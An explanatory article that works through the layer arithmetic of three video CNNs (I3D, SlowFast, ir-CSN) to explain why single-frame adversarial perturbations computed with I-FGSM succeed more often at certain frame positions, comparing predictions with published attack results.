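# Why some frames are weak points in video CNNs: strides, max pooling and uneven frame use

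## How a video CNN reads a clip, and what an adversarial perturbation is

A video convolutional neural network (video CNN) takes in a short sequence of video frames, or clip, and outputs a label for the action in it, such as "arranging flowers". Like image classifiers, these networks can give the wrong label when someone alters the input by an amount too small for a viewer to notice. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Just One Moment*, altered one frame of a clip at a time and found that in two of the three networks they tested, every fourth frame was far easier to attack than its neighbours. They attributed this to layers that skip time steps and, in one design, to a branch that receives only some of the frames. Their argument relies on a few operations that a video CNN repeats many times, and on a standard method for computing a harmful change to the input.

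### From frames to a weighted sum

A video CNN takes a clip with a fixed number of frames, often 32. In *Non-local Neural Networks*, for example, Wang, Girshick and colleagues (2017) cut 64 consecutive frames out of a video and dropped every other one, so neighbouring frames in their 32-frame clip are two frames apart in the original. At 30 frames per second, such a clip covers about two seconds. Each frame is 224 by 224 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. The clip therefore contains about 4.8 million numbers, with 150,528 in each frame.

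The basic operation on this block is convolution. A filter, which is a small grid of learned weights, slides across the input. At each position, the network multiplies every weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*). A layer applies many filters to the same input and outputs one grid of results, called a channel, for each filter.

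An image convolution moves its filter across height and width. A 3D convolution also moves its filter through time. The filter spans several neighbouring frames, so each output is a weighted sum over nearby pixels in those frames. A 3×3×3 filter covers nine pixels in each of three consecutive frames, 27 positions in all, with separate weights for each colour.

The temporal kernel is the number of consecutive frames a filter covers, or the number of time steps deeper in the network, where the input consists of earlier outputs rather than frames. With a temporal kernel of 1, a filter processes each frame separately and cannot detect motion. *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks* (Tran, Bourdev and colleagues, 2014) compared temporal kernels of 1, 3, 5 and 7 in otherwise matched networks on UCF101, a collection of clips of 101 human actions. A kernel of 3 did best,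 and a kernel of 1 did clearly worse than the rest.

### Stride, padding and pooling on eight frames

If we keep only one pixel from each frame of an eight-frame clip, the clip becomes eight numbers, such as 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 1. With a temporal kernel of 3 and weights 1, 2, 1, the filter's first output covers frames 1 to 3 and equals 1·3 + 2·1 + 1·4 = 9. The outputs that follow depend on the temporal stride, which is the number of time steps the filter moves between outputs, and on padding, the zeros a designer adds at both ends so that the filter can cover the edges.

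| Setting | Frames under each window | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Stride 1, no padding | 1–3, 2–4, 3–5, 4–6, 5–7, 6–8 | 9, 10, 11, 20, 25, 14 |
| Stride 2, no padding | 1–3, 3–5, 5–7 | 9, 11, 25 |
| Stride 2, one zero at each end | (zero) 1–2, 2–4, 4–6, 6–8 | 7, 10, 20, 14 |

Dumoulin and Visin give the general rule for the number of outputs. With *i* input steps, kernel *k*, stride *s* and *p* zeros at each end, it is

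$$o=\left\lfloor \frac{i+2p-k}{s}\right\rfloor+1,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. For the second row of the table, (8 − 3)/2 is 2.5, which rounds down to 2 and gives three outputs. The rounding has a victim. The last window stops at frame 7, and frame 8 plays no part in the result at all.

As Dumoulin and Visin point out, using a stride of 2 is equivalent to running the filter at stride 1 and discarding every other output. The stride-2 outputs here, 9, 11 and 25, are the first, third and fifth of the six outputs in the row above.

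Padding keeps convolutional layers from shrinking their input at the edges. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a 240×240 pixel image that ten layers of 5×5 filters reduce to 200×200, about 30% less area. The proportional loss would be greater in time because clips are short. Ten layers with a temporal kernel of 3 and no padding would cut 32 time steps to 12. Padding with zeros prevents this, but filters at the first and last frames then work partly on zeros instead of real video.

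A stride can make some frames count more than others, depending on the weights. In the toy clip's padded row, frames 2, 4 and 6 each fall under two windows, while the odd-numbered frames fall under only one. With weights 1, 1, 1, the three shared frames would count double. With weights 1, 2, 1, each odd-numbered frame sits under the middle weight, so every frame except the last has a total weight of 2.

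Max pooling is the other common way to shrink the input. A pooling window slides along the input like a filter, but it has no weights and outputs only the largest value it covers. With a window of 2 and a stride of 2, the padded outputs 7, 10, 20, 14 become 10 and 20. The two strides of 2 multiply to a combined stride of 4, so eight frames have become two time steps. Nothing from frames 1, 7 and 8 remains, because they fed only the discarded outputs, 7 and 14. In another clip, other values would be the largest, so max pooling drops different frames in different clips. As long as the pooling windows cover every time step, it doesn't consistently drop frames at any fixed position.

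### Why designers shrink time

The most obvious reason to reduce the number of time steps in a video CNN is to save computation. The number of arithmetic operations in a 3D convolution layer is proportional to T × H × W, the number of time steps times the height times the width (Tran, Wang and colleagues, 2019, *Video Classification with Channel-Separated Convolutional Networks*). Halving the time steps early in the network therefore halves the number of operations in each later layer.

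Memory is also limited. In *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*, Carreira and Zisserman (2017) rebuilt an older 3D network and changed the temporal stride of its first pooling layer from 1 to 2, which reduced memory use and let them train on 15 videos at once per graphics processor.

A larger stride also lets a longer stretch of video affect each value in later layers. In the toy clip, a second filter spanning three outputs of the first would cover five frames at stride 1 and seven at stride 2. This effect builds up over many layers. In Carreira and Zisserman's main network, the stretch that can affect a single value grows from 7 frames in the early layers to 99 near the output.

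Several designers knew that shrinking a clip in time has drawbacks, so they delayed it. Carreira and Zisserman warned that if the receptive field grows too quickly in time relative to space, the network may confuse the edges of different objects, so they did not pool over time in their first two max-pooling layers. The 2014 network of Tran and colleagues also pools only height and width at first, to preserve early timing information. These choices affect how soon fine timing is lost, which is a separate question from whether each frame influences the output equally.

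### Changing the input to raise the loss

Training a classifier requires a loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier is. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label, so it is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 2.3 when it is 10%. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how fast the loss would change as each weight changes, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

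An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change as each pixel value increases. The attacker then shifts each value slightly in the direction that raises the loss. Together, these shifts form an adversarial perturbation, a small change computed to make the network err.

The same gradient measures how much a frame matters. In the toy clip, suppose a last layer adds the two pooled values, 10 and 20, into a score of 30. Raising each frame in turn by 1 raises the score by 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0. In a real network, one can measure a frame's influence by adding up the absolute values of the gradient over all its pixel values. Changing each of those pixel values by at most a small amount ε can then raise the loss by up to roughly ε times that sum. This estimate holds only for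 small changes, because the gradient changes with the input.

A perturbation stays hidden mainly because the limit ε is small. On the 0 to 255 scale, ε = 2 allows a change of less than 1% of the range, and ε = 16 allows about 6%. Papers that put pixel values between 0 and 1 would write ε = 16 as 0.063. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) kept ε at 16 or below in the main experiments of *Adversarial examples in the physical world* because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all.

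In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that tiny changes to many input values can flip a label because their effects add up when they all push the output the same way. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results. If it has *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, changing each input by at most ε can shift the output by up to ε·*m*·*n*. For the 150,528 values of one frame, with weights of size 0.001 and ε = 2, that is about 301. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and would typically shift the output by less than 1. Deep networks are not linear, so applying this explanation to a real video CNN is a hypothesis, but it fits two of the paper's results. A perturbation computed in one step from the gradient fooled a wide range of networks, and training on random noise gave almost no protection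 against it.

That one-step method adds ε times the sign of the gradient, so every value moves by the full ε, up or down. Kurakin and colleagues split the move into small steps and recomputed the gradient after each. They called this the basic iterative method; Hwang and colleagues call it I-FGSM, the iterative fast gradient sign method, and apply it to a single frame *i* of the clip:

$$X^{n+1}(i)=\mathrm{Clip}\left\{X^{n}(i)+\frac{\epsilon}{N}\,\mathrm{sgn}\!\left(\nabla_{X^{n}(i)}J(X^{n},y)\right)\right\}$$

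Here $X^{n}$ is the clip after *n* steps, *y* its correct label, *J* the loss and *N* the number of steps, which is 30 in the reported results. The sign function keeps only whether each gradient value is positive or negative. The "Clip" operation, not to be confused with the video clip, keeps each pixel value between 0 and 255 and within ε of the original. Since 30 steps of ε/30 add up to ε, a pixel value can move the full ε only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. The other frames of the clip never change.

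I-FGSM is a strong attack but not the strongest possible. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the one-step version as "designed to be *fast*, rather than optimal" and reports better results for the iterative one. When I-FGSM fails on a frame, another perturbation within the same ε might still succeed.

The fooling rate is the share of correctly classified clips that the network misclassifies after the perturbation. If the network classifies 1,000 clips correctly and then misclassifies 900 of them once they are perturbed, the rate is 0.9. Hwang and colleagues give no formal definition, but they start from a clip that the network labels correctly and count any wrong label as a success. In their opening example, perturbing one frame changes the label from "arranging flowers" to "peeling apples".

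All of this assumes an attacker who knows the network's design and weights, since computing the gradient requires both. Researchers call this the white-box setting, and Hwang and colleagues worked in it. An attacker who can only submit clips and see the network's answers cannot compute the gradient directly, but can estimate it from many slightly altered queries, or compute the perturbation on a different network and hope that it works on the target too. The second method often works on images. Kurakin and colleagues fooled an image-recognition app on a phone with printed pictures they had made without access to the app's model. Still, a white-box fooling rate describes what a well-informed attacker can do, and it can be much higher than the rate an outsider would achieve.

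### The clips and the three networks

Hwang and colleagues took their clips from Kinetics-400, a dataset that Kay, Carreira and colleagues built from YouTube videos and described in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (2017). It originally held 306,245 clips of about ten seconds, each from a different video, in 400 classes of human action such as "playing violin" or "shaking hands". Each class had 250 to 1,000 clips for training, 50 for validation and 100 for testing. For their attacks, Hwang and colleagues randomly chose ten test clips per class, 4,000 in all.

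Kay and colleagues found the clips by running image classifiers over the individual frames of candidate videos. They cut out five seconds on either side of a high-scoring moment and kept the clip if at least three paid workers confirmed the action. Many clips therefore contain a frame that is enough to identify the action, though some classes need motion. For example, a still image may not distinguish dribbling a basketball from dunking it. The identifying frame can fall anywhere in a clip, so the content of the videos gives no obvious reason for every fourth position to be special.

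Two features of the dataset make the numbers slightly less reliable. Each clip has one label even when it shows two of the listed actions, such as texting while driving a car, so a switch from one true label to the other would count as a successful attack. The dataset has also shrunk. *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset* (Smaira, Carreira and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of 683 clips per class in October 2020, or about 273,000 in total, and 303 in the smallest class, compared with an original minimum of 400. Research groups that downloaded the videos in different years may have tested on different clips.

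The three networks date from 2017 to 2019 and handle time differently. I3D takes a network trained on still images and extends its two-dimensional filters along the time axis. Hwang and colleagues used the version by Wang and colleagues, which builds on a 50-layer image network. SlowFast, from *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition* (Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues, 2018), runs two branches in parallel, a slow one that processes a few widely spaced frames and a lightweight fast one that processes many more. ir-CSN (Tran and colleagues, 2019) saves computation by filtering each channel separately across space and time, while other layers mix the channels at each point.

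## What the layer arithmetic predicts for each frame

I3D, SlowFast and ir-CSN treat time differently from their first layers onward, and those layers are simple enough to work through by hand. For each frame, one can count the filter windows that cover it and add up the weights applied to it. Combined with a rule that relates the gradient to the damage, these totals predict which frames should be easiest to attack, before anyone has run an attack.

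### The influence of a single frame

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues showed in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2019) that a small attack of size ε can raise the loss *J* of any differentiable classifier by about ε times the summed absolute gradient.

In a one frame attack, the change is zero everywhere outside frame *i*, so only the terms of that frame remain:

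$$\Delta J \approx \epsilon\, G(i),\qquad G(i)=\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{frame } i}\left|\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_p}\right|.$$

*G*(*i*) is the frame influence. Dividing it by its sum over all 32 frames gives each frame's share of the clip's total.

Suppose a network gives the correct label a probability of 90%, which is a loss of about 0.1. Another label can become equally probable when the correct label falls to 50%, where the loss is about 0.7, so the attacker needs to raise the loss by about 0.6. With ε = 2, a frame influence of 0.3 is enough. Spread over the frame's 150,528 values, that is an average gradient of about two millionths. A frame with a tenth of that influence would need ε = 20 for the same rise, which is more than the largest ε that Hwang and colleagues tried.

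The rule is exact only for infinitely small changes, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues checked it on images. They trained many copies of one convolutional network with methods that shrink the gradient to different degrees, then attacked each copy with changes of up to 0.5% of the pixel range. The share of images that an attack could flip depended on the average size of the gradient, along nearly the same curve for every training method. On the 0 to 255 scale, 0.5% is about 1.3, which is close to the smallest ε in the video experiments, 2, and about a twelfth of the largest, 16. The test compared whole networks, not parts of one input, so it supports the step to single frames only indirectly.

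Loss can also rise without more wrong labels. In the same experiments, the networks' test loss rose late in training while their test error kept falling. Frame influence can rank a clip's frames by how far an attack should push the loss, but it does not give a fooling rate.

### Uneven overlap

Work on image generation gives a reason to expect some frames to have more influence than others. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) studied a faint checkerboard pattern that many image generators left in their pictures. These generators enlarge a small grid of values with an operation called deconvolution, in which each value contributes to a patch of the larger grid. When the stride (the spacing of the patches) does not divide the patch size evenly, the patches overlap more in some places than in others. With patches 3 values wide and a stride of 2, some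 positions along a line receive twice as many contributions as their neighbours, and in two dimensions the factor is four.

Computing a classifier's gradient runs its convolutions backwards. A convolution window combines values from several time steps into one output, and in the backward pass the gradient at that output spreads to every step in the window. A step covered by two windows receives two contributions. The table shows how many windows cover each of four successive steps, away from the ends of the clip.

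| Temporal kernel | Temporal stride | Windows over four successive steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2, 1, 2, 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3, 2, 3, 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 2, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |

The count is the same for every step only if the kernel length is a multiple of the stride. In the last row, the kernel is shorter than the stride, so the layer skips every second step.

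Odena and colleagues saw the effect in a trained generative adversarial network, where one network makes images and a second, the discriminator, scores them and supplies the gradient that trains the first. When the discriminator's first layer had a stride of 2, the generated images showed a strong pattern with a period of 2 pixels, but the pattern was very mild with an ordinary first layer.

In two sentences near the end, they drew a connection to adversarial examples, suggesting that if some pixels affect the output much more than others, small changes to those pixels may have outsized effects. They added, "We have not investigated this." The conjecture concerned pixels in images, but the same argument applies to frames, and a clip has so few frames that an attacker can try them all.

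The contributions depend on the weights as well as the overlap. A network could in principle learn weights that cancel uneven overlap, but Odena and colleagues found that generators struggle to do this, and that even generators with perfectly even overlap often learn filters that cause similar patterns. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give a small example in which every pixel lies under exactly one window. They slide a 2×2 filter with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 over an image at stride 2 and add up the outputs. One pixel in four then has a gradient of −1 and the rest have a gradient of 1. This pattern doesn't make any pixel a better target for an attacker, because the gradients all have the same absolute value and the attacker can choose the sign of each change. If the last weight were −3, one pixel in four would count three times as much as its neighbours.

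### Counting routes to the output

With more than one layer, counting the windows over a frame is not enough, because each window's output is itself covered by windows in the next layer. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) count the routes through a whole image network by setting every weight to 1 and computing the gradient of the last convolutional layer's summed output. Each route then contributes exactly 1, so the gradient at a pixel equals the number of routes from that pixel to the output.

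Their maps show a checkerboard for ResNets, the family of image networks on which all three video networks build. VGG-19, an older image network, shrinks its input with pooling windows of length 2 and stride 2, and its map shows a checkerboard only when the windows are widened to 3. Alsallakh and colleagues say that a checkerboard can appear when the kernel is larger than the stride. But a larger kernel does not always make the count uneven, as the row for kernel 4 and stride 2 shows.

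If all weights were equal, a frame's gradient would be proportional to its number of routes. In a new network with random weights, contributions from separate routes have unrelated signs and partly cancel, so the gradient grows roughly with the square root of the number of routes. A frame with twice as many routes would then have a gradient about 1.4 times as large. Training can raise or lower this ratio.

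This also resolves an apparent conflict with Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who proved that in such an untrained network the overall size of the gradient hardly depends on how the layers are arranged. A structural weakness is still possible because the theorem fixes only the total, and a one-frame attack depends on how that total is divided among the frames. To conclude that every input gets an equal share, they had to assume that the routes from all inputs to the output have the same statistics. They write that strided layers satisfy this exactly if the "layer-size" is a multiple of the stride. That is correct if "layer-size" means the length of the filter, but not if it means the length of the input, because I3D shows that the frames of a 32-frame clip can differ even though 32 is a multiple of 4.

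### I3D, frame by frame

I3D's first two layers both shorten the clip. According to Hwang and colleagues, the first is a convolution with a temporal kernel of 5 and a temporal stride of 2, and the second is a max-pooling layer with a temporal length of 1 and a temporal stride of 2. They do not mention the padding, which determines where the windows fall, but their networks came from MMAction2, an open-source library of video models. The current version of OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmaction.models.backbones.resnet3d* pads each end of the clip with (k − 1)/2 zeros, rounded down, where k is the kernel length, so a kernel of 5 gets two zeros at each end.

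The convolution turns 32 frames into 16 time steps: (32 + 4 − 5)/2 = 15.5, which rounds down to 15, and the output formula then adds 1. The first window covers two zeros and frames 1–3, the next three cover frames 1–5, 3–7 and 5–9, and the sixteenth covers frames 29–32 and one zero.

The pooling layer keeps the eight odd-numbered steps, from the first to the fifteenth. Their windows cover frames 1–3, 3–7, 7–11, 11–15, 15–19, 19–23, 23–27 and 27–31. Along the time axis, the two layers therefore act like a single filter with a kernel of 5 and a stride of 4, so neighbouring windows share exactly one frame.

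Frame 32, the last frame, appears only in the sixteenth window, which the pooling layer discards. If the padding is as in the current code, the gradient for frame 32 is exactly zero, and no change to that frame can alter the label, whatever the ε. A single successful attack on frame 32 would mean that some part of this arithmetic is wrong.

If all weights were equal, frames 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 27 would count double. In the trained first layer, however, Hwang and colleagues found average weight sizes of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10 at the five temporal positions, so the filter's output depends mostly on the last of its five frames. The next table combines the windows with these sizes.

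| Frames | Position in the kept windows | Number of windows | Summed weight size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, … 27 | fifth in one, first in the next | 2 | 0.11 |
| 4, 8, … 28 | second | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1, 5, … 29 | third | 1 | 0.02 |
| 2, 6, … 30 | fourth | 1 | 0.03 |
| 31 | fifth | 1 | 0.10 |
| 32 | none | 0 | 0 |

In any four consecutive frames away from the ends, the weight sizes add up to 0.17. The frame in the series 3, 7, 11 accounts for 0.11, or 65%. The frame just before it accounts for 18%, the one before that 12%, and the one just after it 6%. Hwang and colleagues do not give these shares, which are calculated from their published averages. The shares are rough because the averages are rounded to two decimals. A published 0.01 could be from 0.005 to 0.015, so the largest share could be between about 57% and 73%, and the ratio between the heaviest and lightest frames could be from about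 7 to 24.

Taken at face value, the ratio of 11 means that ε = 2 on frame 7 should raise the loss about as much as ε = 22 on frame 8.

The two explanations differ on frame 31. It lies under one window, so counting routes alone ranks it equal to frames 28, 29 and 30. The weights give it 0.10, nearly as much as frame 27. Hwang and colleagues list frame 31 as the most vulnerable frame, which supports the explanation based on weights. The double coverage of frames 3 to 27 adds only 0.01 to the 0.10 they already have, and almost nothing if the two contributions have unrelated signs. Uneven overlap in the sense of Odena and colleagues therefore matters little in this network. Neither explanation accounts for why frame 31 is more vulnerable than frame 27.

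The uneven weights would do no harm at a stride of 1, because every frame away from the ends would pass under all five filter positions and receive the full 0.17. At an effective stride of 4, most frames pass under only one position and receive only its weight. The pattern therefore repeats every 4 frames, and which frames are heavy depends on the weights. If training had put the largest weight in the middle of the filter, the heavy frames would be 1, 5, 9 and so on.

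The weakness of I3D is therefore only partly structural, and it also depends on where the weights came from. I3D starts from a network for still images. OpenMMLab's code copies each image filter to all five temporal positions and divides it by five, so the five positions are identical. The heavy frames would then start with two of every five windows, a share of 40% against 20% for each of the others. If the tested network began this way, video training raised their share from 40% to about 65%.

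It is unclear why training should favour the fifth position. Alsallakh and colleagues found that filters in image networks become asymmetric when a layer with a stride uses its padding on one side only, because the filters are repeatedly applied to zeros on that side during training. In I3D, an input of 32 frames does not meet their condition for avoiding this, whereas 29 or 33 frames would. With 32 frames, the first kept window contains two zeros and the last contains none. The zeros fall on the first two positions, which is consistent with those positions having the smallest weights. But padding can be at most part of the explanation, because only one window in eight contains zeros, and the third and fourth positions also have small weights even though zeros never fall on them.

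The calculation ignores the signs of the weights and all later layers, and either could change the numbers. It uses the weights' average sizes, while the true gradient adds up positive and negative contributions from many filters. The later layers cannot restore what the first two dropped, because every route from a frame to the output runs through the eight kept time steps, but they can give some filters more influence than others. If the filters with unusually large weights in the second position mattered most for the label, frames 4, 8 and 12 would count for more than 6%.

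### Where the maximum comes in, and where it doesn't

I3D's first max-pooling layer has a window three pixels high, three pixels wide and one time step long, so it compares neighbouring pixels but never compares two moments. It therefore cannot cause the pattern by keeping the largest value and throwing away the weaker frames. Its only effect in time is to skip frames. *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (Hwang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) also describes it as a layer that drops every other frame.

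The skipping still matters a great deal. After the convolution alone, each odd-numbered frame has a total weight of 0.13, from the first, third and fifth kernel positions, and each even-numbered frame has 0.04, from the second and fourth. The pooling layer then discards every second window, which leaves frames 3, 7 and 11 with 0.11 and frames 5, 9 and 13 with 0.02, so the pattern's period grows from 2 frames to 4. The max-pooling layer does emphasise the asymmetry, as Hwang and colleagues say, but through its stride rather than by taking the maximum.

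Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*, point to the same effect across the pixels of an image. Two of the image networks they worked with contain 1×1 convolutions with a stride of 2. Such a layer reads one pixel in four on a fixed grid, and only those pixels receive any gradient through it.

When a max pooling window does span several time steps, it passes on only the largest value, and the gradient returns only to the step that supplied it. With windows of length 2 at stride 2, half of the steps at each pixel receive no gradient in any one clip. The steps that supply the largest values change from clip to clip, so an attacker could not know in advance which frame is weak. With windows of length 3 at stride 2, every second step falls in two windows instead of one, and a fixed pattern can return.

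OpenMMLab's MMAction2 can also insert a layer of this sort, a second pooling layer with a temporal length of 2 and a stride of 2, after the first group of ResNet layers. It is on by default, but a model's settings can turn it off. It makes little difference to the prediction, because each of the eight kept steps falls in exactly one pooling window and already contains the same mixture of heavy and light frames. The layer could affect whether frame 7 or frame 11 matters more in a given clip, but it could not move the weight to frame 8.

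### SlowFast

SlowFast uses frames unevenly by design. Feichtenhofer and colleagues reasoned that the identity, colour and lighting of things in a video change slowly, so a few frames are enough to recognise them, while movement needs finer sampling in time. In the version that Hwang and colleagues tested, the slow branch takes every fourth frame of the 32 (1, 5, 9 and so on up to 29), and the fast branch takes all of them.

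In OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmaction.models.backbones.resnet3d_slowfast*, the slow branch picks its frames by nearest neighbour, without averaging, so frames 2, 3 and 4 contribute nothing to its input. Its first convolution has a temporal kernel of 1, while the fast branch's has a temporal kernel of 5 and a stride of 1. Neither branch pools over time. Within the fast branch, every frame away from the ends therefore has the same number of routes. By default, the fast branch's first layer has 8 channels and the slow branch's has 64.

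The forecast is that frames 1, 5, 9 and so on should be the easy targets, since they enter both branches. How much easier depends on how much the trained network relies on the slow branch, and the layout does not tell. Suppose a share *a* of the total influence runs directly from the input into the slow branch, divided equally among its eight frames, and the rest is divided equally among all 32. The ratio between a frame that enters both branches and one that enters only the fast branch is then

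$$1+\frac{4a}{1-a}.$$

A frame in both branches counts twice as much as its neighbours when *a* is 20%, five times as much at 50%, and seventeen times as much at 80%. Sampling every fourth frame produces a pattern at any value of *a* above zero, but the pattern would be severe only in a network that relies heavily on its slow branch.

Hwang and colleagues describe the remaining frames as going through the fast branch only, which leaves out the links between the branches. At several depths, SlowFast passes the fast branch's results through a small convolution and joins them to the slow branch. In OpenMMLab's code, this convolution has a default kernel of 5 and a stride equal to the ratio of the two sampling rates, which is 4 in the tested version. This is the same combination as in I3D, with the same windows, and it favours time steps 3, 7, 11 and so on. These are not the frames that enter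 the slow branch directly.

The links slightly favour the same frames as the slow branch does, because the fast branch has already mixed neighbouring frames before the first link. With all weights set to 1, a frame in the middle of the clip reaches the link through five time steps of the fast branch, and the link counts some steps double. Frame 9 has 7 routes, because two of its five steps (7 to 11) are counted double. Frames 10, 11 and 12 have 6 routes each, because only one of their five steps is. A ratio of 7 to 6 is too small to produce a striking pattern unless the weights strengthen it.

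PyTorchVideo, a separate library of video models, instead gives the link a kernel of 7 and a stride of 4, so one step in four falls in one window and the other three each fall in two.

### ir-CSN

The third network, ir-CSN, gives little reason to expect a repeating pattern. Hwang and colleagues report that its first convolution and first pooling layer both have a temporal stride of 1, so these layers process all frames away from the ends in the same way. They use this to explain why ir-CSN shows no repeating pattern.

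Any later layer that skipped time steps would bring some unevenness back, but in a weaker form, because the ordinary layers before it spread each frame over its neighbours. A layer with a temporal kernel of 3, a stride of 2 and all weights set to 1 gives every second frame twice as many routes as its neighbours if it reads the frames directly. With one ordinary layer of kernel 3 and stride 1 in front of it, also with all weights set to 1, the ratio falls from 2:1 to 5:4, and with two such layers it falls to 14:13. Odena and colleagues noted the same damping in image generators. ResNets also contain shortcuts that bypass some layers, so in practice the unevenness would shrink less.

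The position of a stride matters as much as its size. I3D skips time steps in the layers that read the raw frames, before information from neighboring frames has been mixed. If the same total stride were placed deep in the network, every frame would have nearly the same number of routes to the output. Designers who delayed temporal downsampling to preserve early timing information may also have evened out the influence of the frames without meaning to.

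Counting routes through the layers underestimates the influence of the frames at the two ends of the clip. With a filter of length 3 and one zero of padding, the first frame lies in two windows and a middle frame lies in three. The gap widens with depth. The first frame has 5 routes for every 9 of a middle frame after two layers, and 13 for every 27 after three. Alsallakh and colleagues found a similar decline towards the borders throughout their maps of zero-padded image networks. The first and last frames of ir-CSN should therefore be the hardest to attack, but Hwang and colleagues found that fooling rates rise towards both ends and are highest at frame 1. They suggest that the zeros next to the edge frames make a perturbation there stand out more, but they did not test this.

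## Single-frame tests on three trained video networks

Based on the layers alone, I3D should be weakest at frames 3, 7, 11 and so on, SlowFast at 1, 5, 9 and so on, and ir-CSN should have no repeating pattern. Hwang and colleagues found the same weak frames by attacking every frame in turn. They called the peaks surprising and explained them from the layers afterwards. Their measurement is simple and fairly solid, but their explanation is harder to confirm.

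### Thirty-two attacks on every clip

Hwang and colleagues tested pretrained networks by perturbing one frame position at a time, from frame 1 to frame 32, in each of the 4,000 clips and leaving the other 31 frames unchanged. At each position they ran I-FGSM with an ε of 2, 4, 8 or 16. They also tried 50 and 100 steps but found 30 sufficient. Each step needs a new gradient, so testing all 32 positions on one network at one ε takes up to 3.84 million gradient computations.

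They then repeated the scan with random noise, changing each pixel value in the chosen frame by a random amount between −64 and 64 without using the gradient.

Hwang and colleagues do not say how many of the 4,000 clips each network initially classified correctly, but their later paper on shuffling frames gives a rough idea. For that paper, they drew ten test clips per class in the same way and found 1,900 that all four of their networks, including the three discussed here, classified correctly. With 1,900 clips, a fooling rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. Every frame position is tested on the same videos, so unusually vulnerable clips would raise the rate at all of them and could not create a peak at one frame.

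### Different networks, different frames

Hwang and colleagues plotted the rates for individual frames as curves and gave only a few of the numbers in their text. The positions of the peaks are still clear, and the table compares them with the frames that the layer arithmetic favours.

| Network | Favoured by the layer arithmetic | High fooling rates | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 3, 7, 11, … 31 | 3, 7, 11, … 31 | Frame 31 |
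| SlowFast | 1, 5, 9, … 29 | 1, 5, 9, … 29 | Frame 29 |
| ir-CSN | No repeating pattern, lower at both ends | No repeating pattern, higher at both ends | Frame 1 |

The pattern was the same at all four values of ε. Testing only one value could be misleading. At ε = 16, for example, nearly every clip flips at I3D's worst frame, so the rate there can hardly rise further and the gap to the other frames may look smaller than it is.

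In the table, I3D and SlowFast peak at different frames. Dividing the frame number by 4 leaves a remainder, or phase, of 3 for I3D's vulnerable frames and 1 for SlowFast's. Both networks came from the same library and received the same videos and attack. If the videos caused the peaks, for example because YouTube compresses some frames more heavily than others, the peaks should fall at the same positions in both networks, and ir-CSN should have them too.

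Hwang and colleagues also could not have adjusted the explanations to fit the results, because SlowFast's design fixes which frames enter the slow branch and the weights of I3D's first layer can be measured. A pattern that repeats every four frames has four possible phases, so two explanations unrelated to the real cause would both match the right phase by chance about one time in sixteen. This is decent evidence, though it would be stronger if someone had written down the prediction beforehand.

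*Temporal Relevance Analysis for Video Action Models* (2022) offers some indirect evidence on how heavily SlowFast relies on its slow branch. The paper measured how networks relate frames to one another and did not test attacks. SlowFast scored much lower than I3D, even though it received more frames. The paper interprets this to mean that the fast branch contributes less than its designers expected to how the network handles time. That would be consistent with the eight slow frames having most of the influence.

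For I3D, frame 32 is a sharper test than the peaks, because neither I-FGSM nor noise should succeed there if the padding is the same as in the current code. Hwang and colleagues do not discuss frame 32 in their text, but they leave it out of their list of vulnerable frames.

### A flat profile is not a safe one

Hwang and colleagues describe ir-CSN as relatively vulnerable overall, with relatively small variations between frames. At ε = 16, the attack fooled the network on 97% of clips at frame 1 and on 75.4% at the frame where it was least effective. The difference is not so small when measured by the share of clips that withstood the attack, which was 3% at frame 1 and about 25% at the least vulnerable frame.

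If a network used all 32 frames evenly, each would have about 3% of the total influence. By the published weight sizes, a heavy frame in I3D has about 8%. If two networks had the same total influence, an attacker would need an ε about 2.6 times as large against the one that spread it evenly, for instance a little over 5 instead of 2, which is still a very small perturbation in one frame.

How evenly a network uses its frames affects which attackers benefit. An attacker who can choose the frame does better against I3D, where an attack on the worst frame succeeds at ε = 2 in 83% of clips, compared with 60% for ir-CSN. An attacker who must hit a frame at random would land on one of I3D's light frames three times out of four, a problem that doesn't arise with ir-CSN.

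### What the noise adds

I-FGSM follows the gradient, so it might fail on a frame that strongly affects the output if the gradient at the starting point leads in a poor direction. Random noise does not depend on the gradient, so if a frame stands out under noise, changing that frame does affect the output more.

Noise is a very inefficient attack, however. If the loss responds equally strongly to every pixel value in a frame, random changes of up to 64 typically shift it about one twentieth as much as computed changes of 2, because most of the random changes cancel out. This estimate treats the network as linear, which is doubtful for changes as large as 64, but it fits the results. Noise fooled the networks on at most about 12% of clips at any frame, while I-FGSM at ε = 2 fooled each network on at least 60% at its most vulnerable frame.

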